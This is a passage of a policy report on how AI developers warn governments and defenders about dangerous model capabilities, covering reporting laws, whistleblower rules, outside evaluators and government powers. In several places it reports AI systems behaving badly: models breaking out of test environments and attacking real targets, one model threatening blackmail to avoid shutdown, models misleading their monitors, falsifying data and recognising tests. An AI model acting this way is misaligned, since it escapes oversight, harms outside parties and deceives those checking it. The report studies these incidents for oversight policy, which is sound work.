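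Heavy penalties for silence may lead a company to report everything. The researchers pointed to the US hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. Fifteen people could not sort through large numbers of trivial findings, so the duty to report needs a clear definition of what must be reported.

#### Which parts exist

Developers, contractors and government institutes all test models, though not always before release, but there is no federal coordinator for their findings. In 2024, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its plans for Astra.

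Three states have since named offices to receive reports from developers. The arrangements for getting warnings to defenders have advanced least. There is no federal coordinator to pass reports on and there are no working groups to receive them, so a developer that wants to warn hospitals or power companies has to find the right people itself.

### What the law requires

The laws differ most in what triggers the duty to report. The table covers the main duties in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois.

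| Law or code | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | A model has "high-impact capabilities", or its developer knows it will | European Commission | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, forecast | The developer writes or updates its safety framework | EU AI Office | With the framework | None for the code itself, which is voluntary |
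| EU code of practice, incidents | A serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As for the AI Act, which also requires incident reports |
| California SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from a model used inside the company | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
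| New York RAISE Act, incidents | A critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, incidents | A critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, internal use | As in California | Emergency management agency | As in California | As above |

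California and Illinois also require notice to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's law is already in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

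#### Notice before a threshold

The EU comes closest to requiring notice in advance. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will have high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers plan their computing budgets before training starts, so this notice can arrive months before release. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but not whether it can, for example, break into a hardened browser, because nearly every frontier model passes the threshold.

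The EU's code of practice also requires developers that sign it to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This is the only duty in the table that resembles a capability warning, and developers send the forecast to the EU's AI Office instead of posting it on a blog. Signing the code is voluntary, however, and the forecast is part of a general framework, so a sudden result such as the one OpenAI got on August 6 would not by itself require a new forecast.

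#### Notice at release

The American laws also require a public document when a model comes out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model, and a system card is enough. The developer can therefore obey the law by publishing the document on the day of release, without giving defenders any advance notice. The EU code asks signatories to send the AI Office a more detailed safety report on each model at about the time of release.

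#### Notice after an incident

The strictest deadlines apply only once something has gone wrong. California counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

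A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses the same four kinds of event. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for the insurance industry, gives matching wording for New York.

A finding that a model has reached "Critical" does not fit any of these descriptions. The break-in at Hugging Face probably doesn't either, since OpenAI reported no deaths and nothing suggests $1 billion in damage. The fourth description doesn't require an injury, so it might cover the break-in. But a prosecutor would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and they may have broken out without deceiving anyone. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, though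 that exclusion might not apply because the July test was meant to measure hacking.

The California Legislature seems to have wanted more than this. It wrote in the law's opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the law's definition of an incident doesn't include the emergence of a capability.

New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary of the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, treats New York's 72 hours as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The difference is irrelevant to a capability warning, which doesn't trigger the deadline in any of the three states.

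Even for incidents, when a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. The governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates for a month before reaching that determination would still have 72 hours to report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the period starts earlier, when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

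#### The internal-use summaries

The best existing channel for a capability warning in American law is the summary of risks from internal use that California and Illinois require of large developers. Developers must submit it even if they have not released the model or had an incident. For example, if OpenAI had assessed the danger of letting its own staff use Astra, a summary of that assessment would eventually have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services.

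Summaries sent every three months could come too late. If a developer gets a result the day after sending one, it might not report that result for about 90 days, which is longer than the time between any of OpenAI's three public warnings and the release that followed. Developers can also propose their own schedule. A better rule would keep the quarterly summary and also require an immediate one whenever a developer concludes that it can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

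The summary might also go no further. California must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, which is reasonable for such sensitive material. The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The same clause covers reports from employees but does not mention the internal-use summaries. The Illinois clause mentions only incident reports. Neither clause lists software maintainers, hospitals or DNA suppliers as recipients, and both allow the state to share reports with the listed recipients but don't require it to.

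#### How California is carrying out its law

In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examined these choices in *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The paper describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence, in which the state trusts companies to manage their own risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies then check the claims. It says that how to sort incident information is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years, and that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

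Their account supports a modest view of SB 53. The law was meant to help lawmakers learn what later laws should contain, and Singer and colleagues say it should not be the last. The Office of Emergency Services is still working out how to sort reports of past harm, so it is unlikely to be ready to alert hospitals about future harm. But it is gaining expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, now works there.

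New York has more room to improve its rules without new legislation, because its new office can adopt regulations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, and Illinois has a similar provision. If Congress created a national coordinator, developers might be able to send one incident report instead of three. Illinois will also require outside audits, and would accept the federal standard only if it required them too.

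### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how long notice can take. In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10.

These dates mean that OpenAI held the information for at least 10 days and possibly as many as 40. The government learned of the access to its own system between 72 and 101 days after it happened. Over the same weeks, by contrast, OpenAI publicly warned of a possible danger from Astra less than a day after reaching its conclusion.

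Such a delay can do damage even if the system took nothing. Computer logs may be overwritten after a few weeks, and without them investigators may not be able to work out what happened. The weakness that let the system in may also have remained open to others.

OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline no matter when in August it found out, and would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it found out on August 26 or later. But access to a portal, without deaths, injuries or enormous losses, would probably not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If it did, the report would go to an American state office. None of the incident-reporting deadlines in the three laws covers telling a foreign government that a model has entered its system.

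The Medicare notice was about an event, not a capability, but the same delay would ruin a capability warning. If OpenAI had waited 40 days after its August 6 conclusion to tell defenders about Astra, the warning would have reached them on September 15, twelve days after the release began. Even a ten-day delay would have used up more than a third of the time they had before the release.

Reporting across borders needs its own arrangements. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, including common approaches to testing and transparency requirements, as Business Standard reported. In the meantime, it would help if each government published the name of one office that accepts urgent reports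 from AI developers at any hour, and each developer agreed to use it.

### Warnings that a company does not issue

Sometimes employees are worried about a model and their company has said nothing, as Axios reported of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them.

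As a warning, the report had many of the faults of a blog post. It was public and gave defenders nothing specific to do, and its sources were anonymous, so nobody could ask them for the test results. It did draw responses from politicians and AI companies. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that putting off action until the next year was indefensible. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

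The behavior the sources described resembles the fourth kind of incident in California's law, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, the company had 15 days to report it to the state. The public cannot find out whether either company filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

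An employee who believes the company should have reported something can go to the authorities. California bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to silence certain employees, or retaliating against them for speaking up. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters most for capability warnings, because a company can train a very dangerous model without breaking any law.

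The protection has limits that would have affected the people who spoke to Axios:

- It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Journalists are not on the list. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress such as Casar would count as a federal authority.
- It applies to "covered employees". Illinois, which uses the same term, defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees something alarming while training a model may fall outside that definition, although Illinois keeps its general whistleblower law in place for other staff.
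- Outside testers are not employees. The 2024 proposal had identified contracted evaluators as people who needed protection, and many of those who test models sign confidentiality agreements.
- General fear of AI is probably not specific enough. An employee with logs of a named model deceiving its monitors would have a much stronger case.

Other laws may protect some of these people, but an employee deciding whether to speak would need a lawyer to find out.

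Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The engrossed Illinois text requires monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors, except any who are accused. The quarterly reports make it harder for directors to say later that nobody told them. An employee who reports anonymously may still be identifiable, because only a handful of people may have seen a particular test result.

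An internal channel is the right place to start if the company might have missed something. It is of little use if the executives know about the result but disagree with the employee about what it means. The employee then needs an outside office with staff who can understand the evidence, and an attorney general's office may not have such staff. The 2024 proposal recommended a whistleblowing unit staffed by AI specialists for this reason.

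### What a usable report contains

The forms that the states plan to use are too short for a warning. California, New York and Illinois ask for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, at least on the standard form, whether it involved internal use. These items all concern what has already happened. The 2024 proposal lists more, including every relevant test and its results, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training, but it omits when the model will be released and what the recipient should do.

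A defender needs six things from a report. The last column gives an invented example, in which a developer writes to a web browser's security team in mid-August.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do, and how much human help it needs | Finds flaws in your browser and builds working attacks without guidance |
| Evidence | Which tests, how many attempts, and who ran them | 6 successes in 40 attempts by our staff; no outside check yet |
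| Confidence | A probability, and what could change it | 70% that it would succeed against your latest version; new results in ten days |
| Expected date | The earliest release, and when similar models may appear elsewhere | No release before October 1; a competitor may match it by January |
| Current access | Who can use the model, with which tools and safeguards | 200 employees in isolated environments, and one government tester |
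| Action requested | What to do, by when, and whom to call | Repair the two attached flaws by September 15 and name an engineer to test others with us |

Different recipients should get different versions of the report. The browser team needs the attached flaws, while a bank only needs to know that it should install updates faster than usual in September. Nobody outside the developer needs to know the model's design or training methods to act on the report.

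The confidence entry would be the biggest improvement on current practice. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a hospital might reasonably ignore the first but cancel staff leave for the second. Developers may resist giving a number because it could turn out to be wrong. California already lets them amend an incident report when they learn more. If capability reports worked the same way, a developer could file early with a low figure and correct it later.

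Developers will be most reluctant to share the expected release date, which competitors and investors would like to know. Recipients would have to keep it confidential, and a developer could promise not to release the model before a given date without saying when it plans to release it.

The report should also require a reply. A recipient could have two working days to confirm that it has read the report and say whether it will do what the developer asked. If it didn't answer, the coordinator would call and then send the report to someone more senior.

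## Who checks the warning

Anyone who receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it. An external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models, can help by identifying warnings that overstate what a model can do and capabilities that the developer has not disclosed.

Overstated warnings waste defenders' time and make them slower to react to the next one. People can overstate a warning without acting in bad faith. In May 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the user's affair if he shut it down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that most news coverage didn't stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) criticized many tests of this kind for lacking control conditions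 and said that people often interpreted the results in "exaggerated or unwarranted ways". The researchers replied that extreme cases show what a model is capable of, which is a fair defense but supports a much weaker claim than most of the headlines made.

A developer may say nothing because it ran the wrong tests, because the model deliberately did badly on them, or because an announcement would be expensive. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that a developer has a model near a dangerous threshold, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance it would announce this. If it announces nothing, the chance that it has such a model falls to about 18%. If an outside evaluator would find and publish half of the cases the developer doesn't announce, silence from both lowers the chance to about 10%. If the evaluator's contract forbids it to publish what it finds, its silence tells the public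 nothing, and the public's estimate stays at about 18%.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs the model with its safeguards switched off, just as the developer's own testers do. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra without refusals. Seeing the model's reasoning also helps. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought but not that of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of Astra's results with those of an older model, GPT-5.5.

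Evaluators need time to test a model, and much more time beforehand to build the tests. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168. An institute that starts building a test when it hears a warning will finish too late.

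The tests also need secure facilities. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran 122 trials of seven models on simulated networks. OpenAI says AISI had turned on live internet access so the models could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. Some models went outside the simulation. AISI published an account, and its list of posts describes the incident as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI has since changed its security and says that work remains. The incident is a reason to doubt that a dangerous model is safer with a government tester than with its developer.

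Specialist staff can find flaws that the developer missed. In July 2025, a US government team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents examined ChatGPT agent and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker, but the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time.

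Finally, an evaluator has to be free to publish, including when it disagrees with the developer or could not finish its tests. The companies have resisted this requirement more than the others.

### The British and American institutes

AISI and its American counterpart test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. AISI also describes its work with Anthropic as voluntary, and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under voluntary agreements, no one can stop a developer from withholding a model or handing it over only a few days before release.

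AISI tests models from different companies, so it can compare them. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of its expert-level cyber tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Because developers define "High" differently, a bank or a hospital can learn more from one shared set of tests than from two companies' labels.

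The American body was called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report reposted by Head Topics. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since.

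The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, the news site The Information reported that three of them would move there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the center more influence and money, and both could happen. But while the center's research stays unpublished, outsiders can't use it to check a warning.

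The center still produces tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the center developed with Scale AI. They keep the questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

The center has a role in the government's voluntary framework for testing models before release. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The document was still unpublished when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) came out, so nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how many days of testing, if any, it provides for.

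### What outsiders found in Astra

At least four outside groups tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI summarized their results in the system card on the day the release began.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unrequested attacks, and the ability to evade monitoring | Attacks outside the task in 60 of 499 simulated runs | Simulated setting; some monitoring tests unfinished |
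| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Three days of testing |
| SecureBio | Biology | SecureBio's highest score yet on a virology test, but a lower score than GPT-5.6 Sol on another | Scores leave out questions the model refused |
| Irregular, a security company | Cyberattack | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No success against fully hardened targets |

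It is unclear whether the American center also tested Astra. For the 27 days between the warning and the release, the public had only OpenAI's account of the danger. A software company that wanted a second opinion before spending money on defenses would have had to wait for one until the day customers began getting the model.

#### The "Critical" finding

Irregular's work bears most directly on whether Astra had reached "Critical". It found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns hardened systems, so these results don't confirm the finding that Astra had reached it.

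The outside results don't refute OpenAI's claim either. If a model had a one-in-five chance of solving each of those seven challenges, it would still fail them all about 21% of the time (0.8^7). OpenAI had also seen Astra break out of a hardened browser, and one real success is better evidence of an ability than several failures are of its absence. The outside results are consistent with a model close to the threshold, and OpenAI remains the main source of evidence that Astra had crossed it.

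Better outside evidence came in December, when AISI reported that the original Astra had also broken into the Zero Energy network in all 11 of its uninterrupted attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had given the models more initial access to the network than it intended. The result is therefore good evidence about what Astra can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether it can get in.

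#### The September 28 results

On September 28, AISI published fuller results on unrequested attacks, 25 days after the release began. In simulated runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed such an attack on a target outside its task 29.2% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

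In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI's own test with decoys had suggested that Astra was much safer. Both results may be right, because the tests used different tasks and targets. Together they show that a model's good behavior in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in another. OpenAI alone would not have produced AISI's result.

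Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure is weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks. AISI thinks the model might behave this way outside a simulation, partly because other models had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated during earlier security incidents. Apollo worried instead that its own results might make the model look safer than it is. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, so Apollo did not treat the low rate of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

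In the results OpenAI published on September 3, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs (12%) to 2 in 500 when AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% reported later. AISI was still running follow-up experiments in early September, so the two percentages probably come from different versions of the test. Customers could see the 12% figure in the Astra system card on release day, but had to wait more than three weeks for the 29.2% figure.

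### Routes to independence

OpenAI decided what access Astra's testers had. Since September 2026, companies and governments have proposed several ways to strengthen outside checks, but most of these efforts have barely started.

| Route | What has begun | What is only promised |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreements | The British and American institutes have tested some models before release | The US framework of August 2026, whose text the White House has not released |
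| Evaluators inside laboratories | METR works inside Anthropic; OpenAI has signed agreements with four groups | Access at OpenAI equal to an employee's |
| White House accord | OpenAI counts its four agreements toward it | An external auditor or evaluator at each company that signed |
| State law | California makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments | California's registry of auditors; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

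#### Evaluators inside laboratories

On September 12, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters account in The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

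Anthropic then announced, on October 15, that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as still off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what they cover.

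Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval, subject to redactions. A new evaluator has to earn Anthropic's trust before it can criticize the company freely. This is a drawback, because a new evaluator may notice things that a familiar one has stopped noticing.

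OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

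Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each group gets only what its assessment needs. He is right about the difference, since an evaluator with an employee's access can come across a problem nobody asked it to look for, while one limited to a list of permitted materials depends on OpenAI having listed the right ones.

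Neither arrangement is mainly designed to check a capability warning. Apollo's four months are longer than the notice OpenAI gave before any of the three releases it warned about, and Apollo is studying models' conduct, not whether the models have crossed a threshold. But evaluators who already have desks and passwords could start work on the day a worrying result arrives. With Astra, they would have had up to four weeks before release, instead of the three days Apollo had.

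Six people also can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. He would rather have METR inside than not, but considers the arrangement a pilot.

#### The accord and the state laws

In late September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed it. An auditor usually checks whether a company did what it promised, whereas an evaluator tests what a model can do. Because the accord accepts either, a company could satisfy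 it with an audit of its paperwork and leave its capability findings unchecked.

State law is firmer but slower. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did. A public registry of auditors would help companies find one, and might expose unqualified auditors if the state checks who joins. It would not require developers to hire a listed auditor or give one access to their systems.

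Illinois goes further by requiring an audit every year from 2028. If such a duty had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have ruled on whether OpenAI followed its own framework. An annual audit would still come too late to check most warnings. If an auditor reports in January and a developer gets a worrying result in February, the next audit is eleven months away, but OpenAI's longest notice before a release was 57 days.

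### Paying for access with independence

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators get access, and their existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not be invited back, which would give later evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

Financial ties make this problem worse. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic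 has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. That would remove the payment, but Anthropic would still decide who gets access.

Employees can be discouraged from talking to evaluators, too. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them, whatever the reason for the firings. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

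The usual reply is that only the developer has the unreleased model, the training records and the logs of what the model did inside the company. An evaluator that rejects the developer's terms will have to wait for the release, when a warning has lost most of its value. The public learned more from Apollo's three days with Astra than it would have if Apollo had been given no access, partly because Apollo was able to explain how little it could establish in that time.

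That is a good reason to accept imperfect access now, but it doesn't justify letting developers set the terms indefinitely. Bank supervision shows that an overseer can depend on companies for money without depending on their permission for access. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, is funded largely by fees from those banks. The banks must pay the fees and open their books, and they can't choose or dismiss their examiners. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a public body assigning the evaluators. Under the present agreements, OpenAI chose Apollo, and Apollo's team leaves after four months unless OpenAI agrees to extend its stay.

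## Who has the power to act on a warning

Suppose outside evaluators confirm a developer's warning and the developer still plans to release the model next week. The evaluators can publish what they found, but they can't stop the release. A government could ask the developer to wait. It could also limit who gets the model, require certain safeguards first, forbid the release, or order the developer to stop training the model and using it internally. And it could alert other governments, whose own companies may be close to developing the same capability.

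A government needs no special law to make a request or raise an alert. It needs legal authority for any action between those two, and in December 2026 that authority varied a great deal.

| Action | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a delay | White House | European Commission | Ministers | Regulators |
| Restrict customers | Commerce Department, for exports; otherwise by agreement | Commission, once the model is on the market | Emergency regulations only | Cyberspace Administration, for services to the public |
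| Require safeguards | No general federal power; states can penalize a developer that breaks its own framework | Commission, after an evaluation | Emergency regulations only | Cyberspace Administration, for services to the public |
| Stop a release | No specific power | Commission can withdraw a model, but probably can't block one in advance | Emergency regulations only | Cyberspace Administration, for services to the public |
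| Stop training | No specific power | Probably none | Emergency regulations only, for training in the UK | None under the rules for generative AI |
| Alert other states | President | Commission and member governments | Ministers | Central government |

### Requests from the White House

The US government has used the mildest of these options. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told his staff on June 24 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

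The request grew out of OpenAI's conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both are White House offices that advise the president and coordinate other agencies, and neither can license an AI model. No statute backed the request, so there were no legal criteria for choosing customers, no limit on how long the preview could last, and no appeal for a company that the government turned down.

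A staggered release can reduce misuse by customers, but it doesn't affect what a model does inside the company that built it. A few weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's own test environment. If the government was worried about cyberattacks, as the involvement of those offices suggests, the restriction it requested applied to the wrong group of users, at least for that incident.

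In August, by the White House's account, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra. OpenAI cooperated both times, so neither case shows what the government could have done if the company had refused. The government would have had some leverage, since federal agencies buy AI models and their goodwill matters to a company facing investigations. But this leverage works better on some companies than on others, and a president can also use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

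The binding powers that come closest were written for other purposes. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before sensitive technology leaves the country. It issued a rule in January 2025 that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, then withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. A new rule could keep weights away from foreign customers but would not stop an American developer from selling the model to Americans. The president can also block dealings with foreigners after declaring an economic emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad, which makes that law a poor fit for a model trained in the United States.

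State laws are the main binding rules for frontier developers in the US, and they rely on reports and penalties rather than official approval of a model. The Trump administration wants to limit these laws. A White House fact sheet about a June 2026 executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists among Trump's achievements an earlier order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei thought the June order should have gone further and required tests for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

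#### The testing center and the Super Intelligence Force

The government's own testing center can't issue orders either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research. When the center took on that role in 2025, under an earlier name, it was told to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an organization that follows science policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told it to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center could still judge models fairly, but a company it decided against, or a foreign government that relied on its decision, might wonder which of these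 duties it had put first.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end around February 1, 2027.

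The Force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to respond better "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. Under that limit, the Force can find out which powers agencies already have and get them to work together, but it can't create a power to block a model. Trump's order of September 29 didn't create one either. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains that the order concerns terminology and tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".

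The Force could still be useful in an emergency. Clayton has access to intelligence on foreign models, and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies for deceptive claims. The panel reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, so a warning that reached Clayton could reach the president the same day. But Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and someone with that view may hesitate to recommend a delay.

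### What the European Commission can do
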